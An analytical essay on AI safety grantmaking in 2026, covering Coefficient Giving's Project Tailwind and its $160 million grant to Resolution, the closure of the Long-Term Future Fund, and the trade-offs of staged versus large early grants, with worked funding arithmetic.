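In the same appeal for job applicants, Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but most of that money was held up because only a tiny number of advisers could find and vet projects or recruit founders for new ones. He expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. The funder routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to, and with one fewer hire, he wrote, that money would usually sit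 in an account for another year.

These figures probably overstate a new grantmaker's value, because money not granted this year can still be granted next year. If a year's delay makes each dollar do a fifth less good, a grantmaker who gets $30 million out one year sooner adds about as much as $6 million in extra grants would, which is still a lot for one employee. The figure would be much higher if transformative AI arrived so soon that money spent a year later would be useless, and much lower if the new grantmaker had to choose weaker projects to spend the money in time.

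A commenter who had sometimes advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled by the claim. The commenter named five established groups that could absorb an extra $10 million, and pointed out that the fund distributes millions after its temporary advisers have looked at applicants for a month or two. The commenter argued that if this was easy, Coefficient Giving could surely do it too, and if it was hard, perhaps the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

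Muehlhauser replied that a good group can be short of money because it wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, because more funding for it would fall below the funder's bar, because staff reviewed it too recently to look again, or because it is waiting its turn. He added that most of any staff time his own team gained would probably go into strategy and active grantmaking, which need far more time and knowledge than responding to applications.

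This reply is fairly convincing, but it narrows the original claim. A shortage of grantmakers explains well why new organizations do not appear, since creating one takes so much work. It explains less well why money does not reach established groups already known to be good, because a funder can make a large renewal without much investigation.

When Caleb Parikh announced in August 2026 that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing, he said he did not think "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck to distributing billions of dollars effectively. He cared more about whether people in AI safety could notice important considerations that others underrated and act on them decisively. He also thought full-time grantmaking was a poor way to develop the deep views this requires.

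Parikh and Muehlhauser both want funders to have better ideas, not just read proposals faster, but they disagree about where those ideas will come from. Muehlhauser wants to give grantmakers more time for strategy, while Parikh expects people who run organizations or do research to notice things that full-time grantmakers miss. Each had some reason to favor his own answer, since Muehlhauser was trying to recruit grantmakers and Parikh was explaining why he and his colleagues were giving up the fund.

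Evidence from the next few years could help settle this. If Coefficient Giving hires many more grantmakers and competent organizations soon start working on the gaps Muehlhauser listed, he was right about the shortage. If the new grantmakers mostly fund larger versions of familiar projects, Parikh's explanation will look better.

The shortage may also affect the size of grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform where donors fund projects in public, counts 43 Coefficient Giving grantmaking staff on teams that focus on AI. If they direct $1 billion in a year, they average about $23 million each. Each grant takes time to investigate, so a busy grantmaker has a reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones, even when the small ones would do more good.

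### Project Tailwind

Project Tailwind, which opened on September 9, 2026, extended the search for founders to the public. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with older industries whose failures can cause serious harm. Aviation has certification authorities and accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and disease surveillance, and finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance. AI had nothing like this until recently. The funder concludes that talented people are the scarcest resource, because a safety ecosystem needs institutions, which need founders.

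The comparison supports the claim that institutions are missing, but several of the older ones have legal powers that a founder cannot get from a grant. A certification authority can ground an aircraft, and a trial regulator can stop a drug from reaching patients. A new nonprofit can inspect an AI company only as far as the company allows, as METR and Redwood found when they investigated OpenAI's agents. Some of the gaps may therefore require a law before a founder can fill them, although a nonprofit can develop methods that a regulator later adopts.

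Besides its public call, Coefficient Giving is starting a program of talent scouts, paying a bounty for successful founder referrals, contacting more people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organizations. Grantmakers mostly hear about friends of friends, and scouts could help with this if they come from outside the funder's usual circle. If the funder pays the bounty when it makes a grant, referrers earn money for finding someone the funder will like, years before anyone knows whether that person can build a useful organization.

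Coefficient Giving's criteria for founders are broad. It wants people who are ambitious, move quickly, set priorities ruthlessly and can build excellent teams. It is especially interested in people with at least one of several kinds of experience, such as machine learning research, auditing, building security-critical systems, or founding and expanding an organization. Previous work in AI safety is not on the list. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's grants from 2016 to 2019 put great weight on whether a leader already shared its values. Coefficient Giving now asks founders to care more about solving big problems than about making big profits, which is a much easier condition to meet.

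Broader criteria should bring in more capable people, but newcomers will find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. A software company can track its revenue, while a nonprofit that tries to prevent a catastrophe may never know whether it succeeded. Coefficient Giving admits this, and adds that experts disagree about fundamental assumptions in the field. An experienced entrepreneur who is used to learning from customers will lose that feedback, and may rely heavily on the funder's views instead.

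In its September statement on scaling its AI and biosecurity work, Coefficient Giving said that many employees of leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. It offers to pay founders and their teams competitive salaries, and treats pay as a problem it can usually solve. People from these companies know how the work is done and which safety measures are written down but not followed. They may also own shares in a former employer, and a founder who plans to audit that employer should not be able to profit from a favorable report.

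Founders may propose ideas that are not on the Tailwind list. Coefficient Giving expects the best founders to have strong opinions about what to do, so it is partly following EA Funds' advice to let people suggest ideas it has not thought of. However, it automatically removes submissions that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems classify as AI-generated, and it may close the call if too many arrive. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the strongest may go directly to a short pitch meeting with staff, who then aim to decide quickly. This saves everyone time, but a short meeting is a much weaker test of whether founders can carry out a plan than of whether they can explain it.

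Tailwind offers three sizes of grant:

| Tier | Amount | Usual period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and check the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Start with a world-class founding team, or expand a group with a strong record |

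A founder can receive pre-seed money as an individual, but a team seeking seed money needs a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, or must be ready to arrange one quickly. Coefficient Giving will also consider for-profit founders if their company is a public-benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a public purpose as well as profit. It warns that these grants take longer.

The periods are not fixed, so a team whose idea is going well after three months can ask for seed money immediately, even if it has pre-seed money for another year. Founders who need less than $200,000 may have to start elsewhere. According to Manifund, one option is the training organization BlueDot Impact, which offers new projects grants of $20,000 to $200,000 and later introductions to Coefficient Giving.

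MATS, one of the funder's successes, began with a grant of about the size that Tailwind now calls pre-seed. In his letter about 2025, Berger recalls giving $250,000 in 2019 to what was then a side project by some students connected with Stanford, who thought there should be a summer program for people entering the field. According to Berger, many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. If so, a funder should make a fair number of small first grants, because it cannot identify future successes just by looking for impressive applicants.

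### The arithmetic of staged funding

An invented example shows why the order of the tiers matters. Suppose ten founding teams each receive $20 million, and each has a 20% chance of producing $150 million worth of good and an 80% chance of producing nothing. Funding all ten costs $200 million and produces $300 million worth of good on average, or $1.50 per dollar spent.

Now suppose the funder can first give each team $1 million for a trial that perfectly identifies which teams will succeed. It spends $10 million on trials and then, on average, $40 million on two good teams. The expected benefit is still $300 million, so the return rises to $6 per dollar spent. If the funder instead learns nothing from the trials and supports all ten teams, it spends $210 million. The return falls to about $1.40 per dollar, and the teams have lost time.

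Real trials will be somewhere in between. The table adds two trials that sometimes give the wrong answer and are equally likely to be wrong about good and bad teams.

| What the funder does | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Return per dollar | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds all ten at once | $200 million | $300 million | 1.5 | $100 million |
| Uses a perfect trial | $50 million | $300 million | 6.0 | $250 million |
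| Uses a trial that is right 80% of the time | $74 million | $240 million | 3.2 | $166 million |
| Uses a trial that is right 60% of the time | $98 million | $180 million | 1.8 | $82 million |
| Learns nothing and funds all ten | $210 million | $300 million | 1.4 | $90 million |

Even the 60% trial improves the return per dollar, because the funder avoids paying for most of the bad teams. But it also turns away 40% of the good ones, and the net benefit falls from $100 million to $82 million. The trial is worthwhile if the funder can spend the $102 million it saves on other grants that produce more than about $1.18 of good per dollar. If it has plenty of money and few good projects, it should fund all ten teams. Coefficient Giving believes that good founders are scarcer than money, so it should worry more than a poorer funder about a rough trial excluding good teams.

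Waiting for a trial's results can also reduce the value of the successful projects. If the funder uses the trial that is right 80% of the time, the trial loses its advantage once the delay reduces their value by more than about 27%. For work that is useful only before transformative AI arrives, a year's delay could easily do that if the funder expects such AI within a few years. The chance to move up after three months therefore matters, because a team that already has convincing evidence does not have to wait for its grant to end, and the funder loses little by starting small.

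Staging is less useful when the funder is already confident in a team. Suppose a team has a chance *p* of succeeding, and success is worth $150 million. A $1 million trial would correctly show whether the team would succeed, but the delay would reduce the value of success by a fifth, to $120 million. Giving the team $20 million immediately has an expected net benefit of 150*p* − 20, in millions of dollars. Running the trial first has an expected net benefit of 100*p* − 1, because the funder always pays for the trial but makes the $20 million grant only if the team passes. The two are equal when *p* is 38%, so a funder that thinks the team's chance is higher should give it the full amount at once.

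The best founders might also refuse a trial. A senior researcher may be willing to leave a secure job for a properly funded organization but not for a year of planning. If one of the two good teams in the example refuses a $1 million grant, the funder runs nine trials and supports one team, at an expected cost of $29 million for a benefit of $150 million. The net benefit of $121 million is still slightly more than that of funding all ten at once. If both good teams refuse, the funder pays for eight trials and finds no good team. Staging therefore works badly if it mainly attracts founders who have no better options.

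How much a trial reveals depends on the project. People who want to build a reporting system for AI incidents can find out within a year whether companies will send them reports. A team developing new theory may need several years to learn whether its approach works. After one year, the funder might know only that the team has hired good people and written interesting papers.

### Resolution's $160 million

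In July 2026, Coefficient Giving skipped the small first grant and promised $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on the theory and practice of AI alignment. The grant is near the top of the largest Tailwind tier. Resolution receives a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution has no other funder for now.

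Resolution, formerly Sequent, had no operating record when it launched, but its founders had unusually strong track records. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), the launch post published in June, introduced a founding team from two existing groups. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and had helped develop the technique of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team, which had run a £30 million program of research grants, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. The two groups had worked together before. A funder can learn a good deal from this history that would otherwise require a trial, such as whether the founders can manage researchers and get along with each other.

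The founders wanted one large organization for several reasons. They argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that partial success in one area of alignment research can often fill a gap in another, but that separate groups might exchange ideas only every six months, which leaves time for very few exchanges if superintelligence arrives in a few years. They also expect AI companies to demand strong security before giving outsiders access to their most capable models, and one large group can spread the cost of that security over many projects. They plan to automate much of the research with AI, which requires a lot of computing power.

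These are better arguments for a large grant than the founders' reputations. With $2 million, Resolution could not have tested whether 60 researchers in constant contact make faster progress than 60 people in ten separate groups. A grant of that size would have shown only how a small group performs, which the field already knows something about. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and an initial $100 million to $150 million, so the guaranteed part of the grant meets the lower end of their fundraising goal.

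Coefficient Giving's own reasons were more general. It wrote in September that it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking had come to expect transformative AI sooner because of progress in AI capabilities and coding agents, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue, and personal experience of using AI. Coefficient Giving also expects much more philanthropic money to arrive, though it does not know how much or when. It argued that money now is worth more than money in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. Of all the grants above $20 million it had made for global catastrophic risks, most were made in 2026.

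These reasons support funding AI safety quickly, but they give less support for granting this organization $160 million. Urgency makes delay more harmful for every grantee, and it also makes mistakes more harmful, because the field will have less time to recover if the money and the researchers go to the wrong place. The expected wave of new donors is even some reason to start with a smaller grant, since another donor might pay for Resolution's expansion once it had results.

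"High conviction" could mean that Coefficient Giving thinks the research is likely to work or that the team is excellent. The founders describe their research directions as bets that could all fail, and they are not confident that automation will succeed in time. The funder is therefore unlikely to have reasoned that Resolution would so probably succeed that it didn't need a trial. A better argument would be that one year of work on alignment theory would reveal too little to justify the wait. If so, a small first grant would have caused delay without reducing the funder's risk much.

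Coefficient Giving moved even faster with a smaller grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its 2016 review of MIRI, for a far smaller grant, had taken one program officer about a hundred hours. The older procedure was surely too slow for the funder's present plans. But 12 days is hardly enough to find out whether a mathematician can run an institute, even if it is enough to check his public reputation.

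Coefficient Giving placed conditions on the last $52 million of its grant to Resolution, so it can keep up to about a third of the total if good researchers refuse to join or the organization cannot use the computing power it planned for. That is a sensible precaution, especially since a large organization may struggle to hire quickly. The arrangement also lets Resolution plan for the full amount without having to apply again.

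Successful hiring and a need for computing power are much weaker evidence that the research is good. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, so successful hiring will partly reflect the size of the grant. The need for computing power is even less informative, because a research group can use a great deal of it on experiments that lead nowhere. A group could therefore meet both conditions while all of its main ideas were failing.

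Successful hiring may do little to serve the purpose of a grant, as one of Resolution's new teams shows. The five-member team will continue MIRI's tradition of agent foundations, which seeks a basic theory of how minds reason and pursue goals. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy's reviewers were mostly unimpressed by MIRI's research, few people would have expected the funder's largest AI safety grant to support this kind of work. The team members are respected specialists, so a funder counting successful hires would have good reason to be pleased. But Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) that such research is "unlikely to be very useful if ASI is developed soon", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He thinks the same of most AI safety work, and generally considers slowing the race toward superintelligence a higher priority.

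Hiring the team may still have been the right decision, since the team is only one part of Resolution, Gillen hopes to use AI to speed up the work, and the theory could be very valuable if superintelligence arrives later than the funder fears. But Coefficient Giving justified its speed partly by the chance of short timelines. If the person leading a team doubts that its work will matter on short timelines, the funder should ask what share of the grant depends on long ones, a share that the number of researchers doesn't reveal.

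According to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders hope to raise at least ten times their initial goal if they can show that they are able to explore many research directions successfully at once. Coefficient Giving could have set a more informative condition by tying some of the $52 million to progress toward that, with outside researchers judging whether the results were real. People who need a good result by a certain date may choose easier problems. A review in which the outside researchers explained what they had learned, including from failures, would reduce that pressure, and the funder would still learn more from it than from a list of employees.

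The grant may also make it harder to start other organizations. Resolution's founders acknowledge in the launch post that the field is short of experienced researchers who could join a founding team, and that Resolution will try to hire the same people. They do not plan to train many beginners for now, so Resolution will hire more experienced researchers than it trains. Two months after the grant, Coefficient Giving was looking for founders through Tailwind, and some of the best candidates may already have had well-paid jobs at Resolution.

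Resolution has tried to limit the damage. It plans to publish its research openly by default, share its automation tools with other groups where security allows, and encourage donors to support smaller organizations. Its base funding also includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers. These measures would help existing groups more than they would help Tailwind find someone to start a new one. To estimate the full downside of the grant, Coefficient Giving would need to ask what Resolution's senior staff would otherwise have done, and in particular how many of them would have founded an organization.

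Outsiders have little information for checking the decision. Manifund found that the grant was missing from Coefficient Giving's public grants database, along with the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute and Redwood's latest grant of more than $70 million. The funder could still publish a numerical forecast for Resolution, as it did for CHAI. The forecast could give the probability that, by a certain date, independent researchers will judge that at least one of Resolution's research directions has made AI alignment more reliable.

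## Small first grants at the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The smallest grant Coefficient Giving offers through Project Tailwind is $200,000, more than four times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. Because its grants were smaller, the Long-Term Future Fund could take a chance on people it knew little about, and its managers often explained why they had done so. They also had to consider that a proposal might have reached them because someone better informed had already declined it.

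### How the managers decided

In early 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) took applications for about a month, then for another two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Its managers voted separately, discussed the proposals, and recommended 23 grants totaling $923,150. The Centre for Effective Altruism still had to check that each grant suited its charitable purposes and was practical to pay. The fund's managers also had other jobs. For example, Helen Toner was on CSET's founding team, and Oliver Habryka, who took no pay from the fund, worked on the discussion site LessWrong.

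By 2021, the fund had three regular managers and three guests, whom it had invited to serve temporarily under close supervision. They scored proposals numerically. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) payout report, four of the six gave the maximum score to a grant for the independent researcher John Wentworth, a fifth scored it lower, and the sixth did not score it. One guest, Evan Hubinger, did not vote on funding for a researcher he was mentoring. Another, Ozzie Gooen, had received $70,000 from the fund two years earlier.

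Linchuan Zhang, who usually writes as Linch, became a guest manager in January 2022. That May, he wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (Linch, 2022) that he had learned mostly from senior grantmakers and other advisers, not from how his own grants turned out. Four months was too short to learn much from results, but managers who train each other this way will probably share some blind spots.

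Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, reported that applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023. Parikh guessed that managers explicitly calculated costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of grants. Zhang more often compared a proposal with a typical grant that barely deserved funding. If the proposal cost three times as much, he asked whether three such grants would do more good. This comparison is quick and accounts for price, but it is harder to apply to a new organization if the typical grant is a six-month stipend for one researcher, because the two have little in common.

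By 2024, the fund was making grants every month instead of in rounds, and Zhang worked for it full-time. One manager led the review of each application, and the managers could settle disagreements by voting, as they did over Alignment Ecosystem Development. Zhang and colleagues write that, as a policy, the fund tended to favor a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because it considered one person's strong enthusiasm a better sign of a possible hit than mild approval from everyone.

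Under this policy, the fund approves more good proposals but also more bad ones. Suppose each of five managers independently has a 40% chance of being excited by a proposal that deserves funding and a 10% chance of being excited by one that doesn't. If one excited manager is enough, the fund will approve 92% of the deserving proposals and 41% of the others. If it requires three, those figures fall to 32% and 1%. The looser rule is reasonable when grants are small and a failed project only wastes the money. It is riskier when a project could do harm, although requiring the other managers to be roughly neutral gives some protection, because a manager who expected harm would presumably object.

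In 2019, the fund manager most excited about a grant usually wrote and signed the explanation. That manager was biased in the grant's favor, but readers could see whose judgment they were trusting. Habryka disclosed that he was the main advocate of a $20,000 grant to a researcher who lived in his group house, and that he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of the researcher's competence.

This openness was hard to keep up. One commenter praised the 2019 explanations but warned that making Habryka defend 14 of them, sometimes against rude questions, would discourage managers from writing more. By 2024, Zhang was writing the longer accounts on everyone's behalf, and most grants got a single line.

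### Grants to new and very young groups

The table lists six grants to early-stage groups, only some of which were new in the strict sense of having no operating record.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Situation when funded | Main published doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | April 2019 | $50,000 | Young nonprofit with two main funders | Hiring limited it more than money did |
| AI Safety Camp | April 2019 | $25,000 | Two camps completed | Conflict at the camp |
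| David Krueger's laboratory | April 2021 | $200,000 | New team at Cambridge | Little control over how he spent the money |
| Manifold | February 2022 | $200,000 | Three founders | Whether forecasting was the team's best use |
| Palisade Research | July 2023 | $98,000 | Not yet a registered charity | None |
| WhiteBox Research | December 2023 | $61,460 | About two staff, piloting a course | None |

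Ought, a nonprofit that aimed to use alignment ideas in real-world applications, had received a small grant in the fund's previous round. The managers had found its approach interesting and its team strong, but understood that it had more trouble hiring people than raising money. They made that grant partly to show what kind of organization they were likely to support in future. In April 2019, they gave Ought $50,000 for largely the same reasons, and also to help diversify its funding, nearly all of which came from two sources.

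If hiring was the obstacle, the money could do little for Ought's research in the short run, so the case for the grant depended mostly on the other two purposes. A grant is a more believable signal than an announcement because the fund has spent money on it, but it only influences founders who read lists of grants. An extra $50,000 also does little to reduce an organization's dependence on two large donors unless other donors then give too.

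AI Safety Camp brings aspiring researchers together for several weeks of online work and a nine-day retreat. It had run two camps when it received $25,000 toward its third. Habryka did not know the organizers well, but past participants had told him broadly good things, and he thought Europe had too few opportunities for people interested in alignment. He was unsure whether the earlier camps had achieved much.

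Habryka's main fear was conflict, which had apparently affected many earlier participants. He also worried that the camp might become the center of alignment work in Europe, in which case its weaknesses could cause long-term problems for everyone there. He wanted the organizers to think about how people who fell out with the camp could still enter the field. He also wanted much more contact with the organizers before recommending a renewal. The fund gave the camp another $85,000 in 2021.

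David Krueger's grant paid for doctoral students and computing power at a new laboratory in Cambridge, so it supported a new team inside an old institution. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who explained the grant, could judge Krueger by his published research and by three research agendas he had helped write. Gleave thought CHAI was the only academic laboratory with enough people working on technical AI safety. He estimated that students trained in such a laboratory would spend six months to a year less catching up after graduating, and he hoped Krueger's laboratory would attract people with no connection to effective altruism. He also looked through a list of prospective students and asked a current student whether computing power was really short.

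Krueger could spend the money as he liked, so some of it might go to a student the fund would have turned down. Gleave accepted this because Krueger had a strong incentive to recruit well and needed to make offers quickly. Gleave also thought the shortage of supervisors might soon end, making the laboratory less influential, but he judged that its short-term impact alone was just enough to justify the grant.

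The Long-Term Future Fund reduced its risk through an agreement with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported Krueger, the first $120,000 would come back to the Long-Term Future Fund. Krueger did not have to wait for the second decision, and neither funder gained by holding back in the hope that the other would pay. This simple way to handle uncertainty about another donor's plans would be just as useful for new organizations.

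Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, was Zhang's first substantive investigation. He recommended $200,000 to pay its three founders for four months. He expected the grant to bring three very capable engineers into altruistic work. He also thought they made a good team, which had impressed early users and was building software much faster than other forecasting projects. These reasons were enough for him, so he did not need to decide whether play-money betting would do much good.

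In June 2023, Zhang wrote that the team had performed at or moderately above his expectations, but that he had become more confused about the value of the grant. Funding for the field had shrunk since early 2022, so $200,000 could have bought more elsewhere than he had assumed. He was also unsure whether forecasting was the best use of the founders' time. But people from Manifold later started Manifund, which now funds AI safety projects, and this gives some support for backing a team rather than its first product.

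Palisade Research best fits the strict definition of a new organization. Zhang and colleagues list $98,000 for its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, and six months of operating costs. Palisade planned to study how AI could be used in attacks, make two or three demonstrations for policymakers, apply for charitable status and hire two part-time assistants. The trial was well designed because anyone could check after six months whether Palisade had done these things. WhiteBox Research received $61,460 for a nine-month pilot of a Manila training program in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

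The fund published neither its reasons for these two grants nor any doubts about them. The lack of explanation is especially unfortunate for WhiteBox, because the managers were raising their bar for mechanistic interpretability at the time, as other funders had begun to support it. They may have thought a course in Manila would reach people nobody else was training. The fund's fullest explanations are often about people and groups that already had a track record, and it mostly published one-line descriptions of its grants to founding teams.

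### A small grant to a large group

MIRI received $50,000 in the same round as Ought. Habryka considered MIRI one of the most competent teams trying to improve the long-term future, but he recommended only $50,000 because it already had solid funding, so the next dollar would probably achieve less than earlier ones had. In the Long-Term Future Fund's explanation of the grant, he wrote that funders had historically given mainly to organizations that could show they needed more money, and he thought this had allowed many small organizations to start.

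But Habryka doubted that this habit was right. An organization's value may depend mostly on its staff, its philosophy and the problem it chose, which stay much the same as it grows. If the average dollar given to MIRI did three times as much good as one given to a new group, for example, MIRI would remain the better choice until the next dollar given to it did only a third as much good as the average one.

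He also saw reasons to spread the money across several groups. He was not confident that he could identify the best ones, and a funder that needs years to judge an organization should start by trying many. Too much money could lead a group to hire too fast, lose focus, or attract people who wanted the money for themselves. He remained confused about how much to give MIRI, which was reasonable because the considerations on each side depended on quantities nobody had measured.

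The largest grant of the round, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Habryka doubted that it could maintain its past impact after its founders and many other early staff had left, but he thought it might have to lay off many of its staff if the fund gave it nothing. Existing groups often have this advantage over founders, because nobody loses a job when a funder rejects a founding team.

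### Proposals that other funders have declined

A small fund suffers from adverse selection if better-informed funders have declined a disproportionate share of the proposals it receives. Suppose 100 founding teams need money and half of them deserve it. A large funder investigates 25 good teams and 25 bad ones and judges 80% of each kind correctly, so it supports 20 good teams and 5 bad ones.

The other 75 teams then apply to a small fund, which is also right 80% of the time. Among the 50 that nobody has investigated, it approves 20 good teams and 5 bad ones, so 80% of these grants go to good teams. Among the 25 that the large funder declined, only 5 are good, and the small fund approves 4 good teams and 4 bad ones, so half of these grants go to good teams. The small fund needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, because a team it approves is much less likely to be good if another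 funder has already declined it.

Gleave was often hesitant to fund doctorates because of adverse selection. Universities, governments and supervisors support most good students, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people whom other funders rejected. In 2021, the fund nevertheless gave $250,000 to Amon Elders, who was ineligible for most of the usual sources of funding. Gleave's reasoning also applies to founders. A team that has only ever wanted $25,000 has not already been rejected by Tailwind, because Tailwind does not make grants that small. Adverse selection is therefore probably less of a problem for very small grants, unless the applicants asked another funder for more and reduced their request after being refused.

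In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Zhang (2023) described how the managers checked applications. One academic proposed research that sounded new, but a scientist in a neighboring field told Zhang that it was already common. In another case, Zhang learned that a different grantmaker had rejected the application, asked why, and heard of serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could have serious consequences. When a colleague had heard rumors about an applicant, Zhang investigated them himself and declined to recommend the applicant if he found credible evidence of plagiarism, fake data or broken contracts.

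The most common reason on his list was that the fund had paid for an applicant's earlier research and found the results too mediocre to justify another grant. A new funder should therefore ask early on about a founder's past grants. Some donors told a manager that they had supported projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would eventually do so anyway. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

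The fund often could not warn other donors about an applicant. Its assessment might include private information, and writing a careful explanation took time. Public criticism could seem like bullying, and might discourage good people from applying. Zhang also worried that other funders would treat a published rejection as fact, though these decisions were often highly subjective. Many funders never asked whether the fund had seen a proposal, and applicants did not always mention that they had been turned down. A private conversation between two grantmakers avoids most of these problems, but it gives an applicant who was judged unfairly no chance to respond.

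Checks can also do harm. Zhang once began investigating some mild concerns about an applicant, only to learn that another grantmaker had already funded the work without, as far as he could tell, doing the same checks. He later became reasonably sure that none of his concerns had come true. He acknowledged that funders who consult each other closely are more likely to make the same mistakes. If every funder defers to the first refusal, one person's error can end a project.

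A Manifund supporter commenting on *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* thought funders should worry less about making bad grants and more about missing a great one. The commenter said Manifold had looked "pretty sketchy" at first and that the startup accelerator Y Combinator and another funder had turned it down. Another participant objected that charitable projects, unlike investments, can do harm.

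The Manifund supporter answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them does 600 units of net good. In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each, three do 1,000 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them does 1,000 units of net harm.

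A check that stops three-quarters of the harmful projects but also half of the great ones would reduce the first set's expected benefit from 600 units to 400 and turn the second set's loss into an expected gain of 250. The commenter thought the first set was more realistic, but offered little evidence beyond intuition and the example of Manifold. The answer probably depends on the kind of project. A pilot course in Manila can do little damage, but a group that contacts politicians or handles dangerous biological information can do a lot, so a fund should check the group far more carefully even if both ask for the same amount.

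### Why the managers closed the fund

Parikh gave several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026. Few other funders supported AI safety when it started in 2017, but others had since set up large programs for technical research, policy, career changes and building the field. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable than grantmaking, including Habryka's new joint funding project, Lightcone Commons.

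Another reason was the legal and reputational risk to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The difficult grants, which included those to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy advocacy, took the charity a disproportionate amount of time. These difficulties matter especially for new organizations, because a funder may have to pay founders as individuals before they incorporate, and some founders will start for-profit companies, as Manifold's did.

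Parikh considered the charity's caution reasonable and described his dislike of it as a preference rather than a problem the next fund would inherit. His view is only partly convincing, because the same charity also houses the successor. EA Funds and the charity are working on better procedures for unusual grants.

The managers could have handed the fund's name to a new team, but Parikh thought the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgment and wanted the new team to earn its own reputation. The fund's policy of trusting one manager's excitement made its results depend on who the managers were, so its nine years of grants are weak evidence about what the successor will achieve.

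The managers kept control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, which they planned to distribute mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest was to go to the successor.

### The Transformative AI Fund's case for small grants

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day the closure became public. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time and was hiring an associate. Its grants will usually be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000. The fund does not expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future, and it leaves established groups to larger funders.

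The fund's main argument is that the field's absorptive capacity, the amount of money its organizations can spend well at a given time, is too low. Money is useful only if someone can use it to hire people and run projects, and EA Funds thinks too few organizations in the field can. It sees many courses and fellowships that develop individuals, but much less support for starting organizations.

EA Funds cites Nan Ransohoff's essay *The third wave of American philanthropy* to show why this is urgent. Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and expects much of the early spending to be on making the transition to advanced AI go well. She argues that at that scale, there would be more money than good places to put it. However, donors may not give as much as they intend, and those whose wealth is in company shares can wait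 many years before giving.

If 5% of the lower estimate went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.85 billion a year. Spending that would take 370 organizations with annual budgets of $5 million, or 37 with budgets of $50 million. EA Funds is therefore right that the field would need more capacity, but it would need fewer new organizations if groups such as Redwood Research could keep growing without getting worse.

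The argument has a timing problem. Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months will disproportionately determine whether the field becomes large enough in time. But a group that spends $100,000 in its first year and triples its budget every year will spend only $2.7 million in its fourth. Small grants made now can prepare the field for donations that arrive around 2030, but they can prepare it for much earlier donations only if larger funders quickly fund the successful pilots, as Coefficient Giving could do through Tailwind.

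EA Funds also argues that large grants to established organizations depend on the earlier, small grants that got those organizations started. This is often true, but CSET began with $55 million and Resolution with $160 million. Resolution still offers some indirect support for the argument, because some of its founders came from Timaeus, a small research group to which the Long-Term Future Fund gave $100,000 toward salaries in April 2024. We cannot tell whether Timaeus would have survived without that money, but a small grant can evidently help people who later build something much larger.

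EA Funds compares its plans with Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly in expectation of larger donations later. But GiveWell had already investigated charities that could use more money, while EA Funds says that AI safety lacks organizations ready to grow. A sudden increase in funding will be harder to spend well if people first have to start the organizations that will receive it.

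The new fund is also small for a funder that relies on occasional great successes. Its seed grant of about $1 million would pay for 23 grants at the Long-Term Future Fund's average size, or ten of $100,000. If each grant had a 5% chance of being a hit, the chance of no hits would be 31% with 23 grants and 60% with ten. The fund would need several times as much money before anyone could reasonably expect a hit, and EA Funds hopes to raise it.

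#### Whether cheaper attempts produce more good founders

EA Funds accepts that good founders are hard to find, but argues that their number is not fixed. Most people who consider starting something must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. Quick and reliable early money makes the attempt less risky, so more people will probably try. According to EA Funds, a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens, and many institutional funders do not make grants that small.

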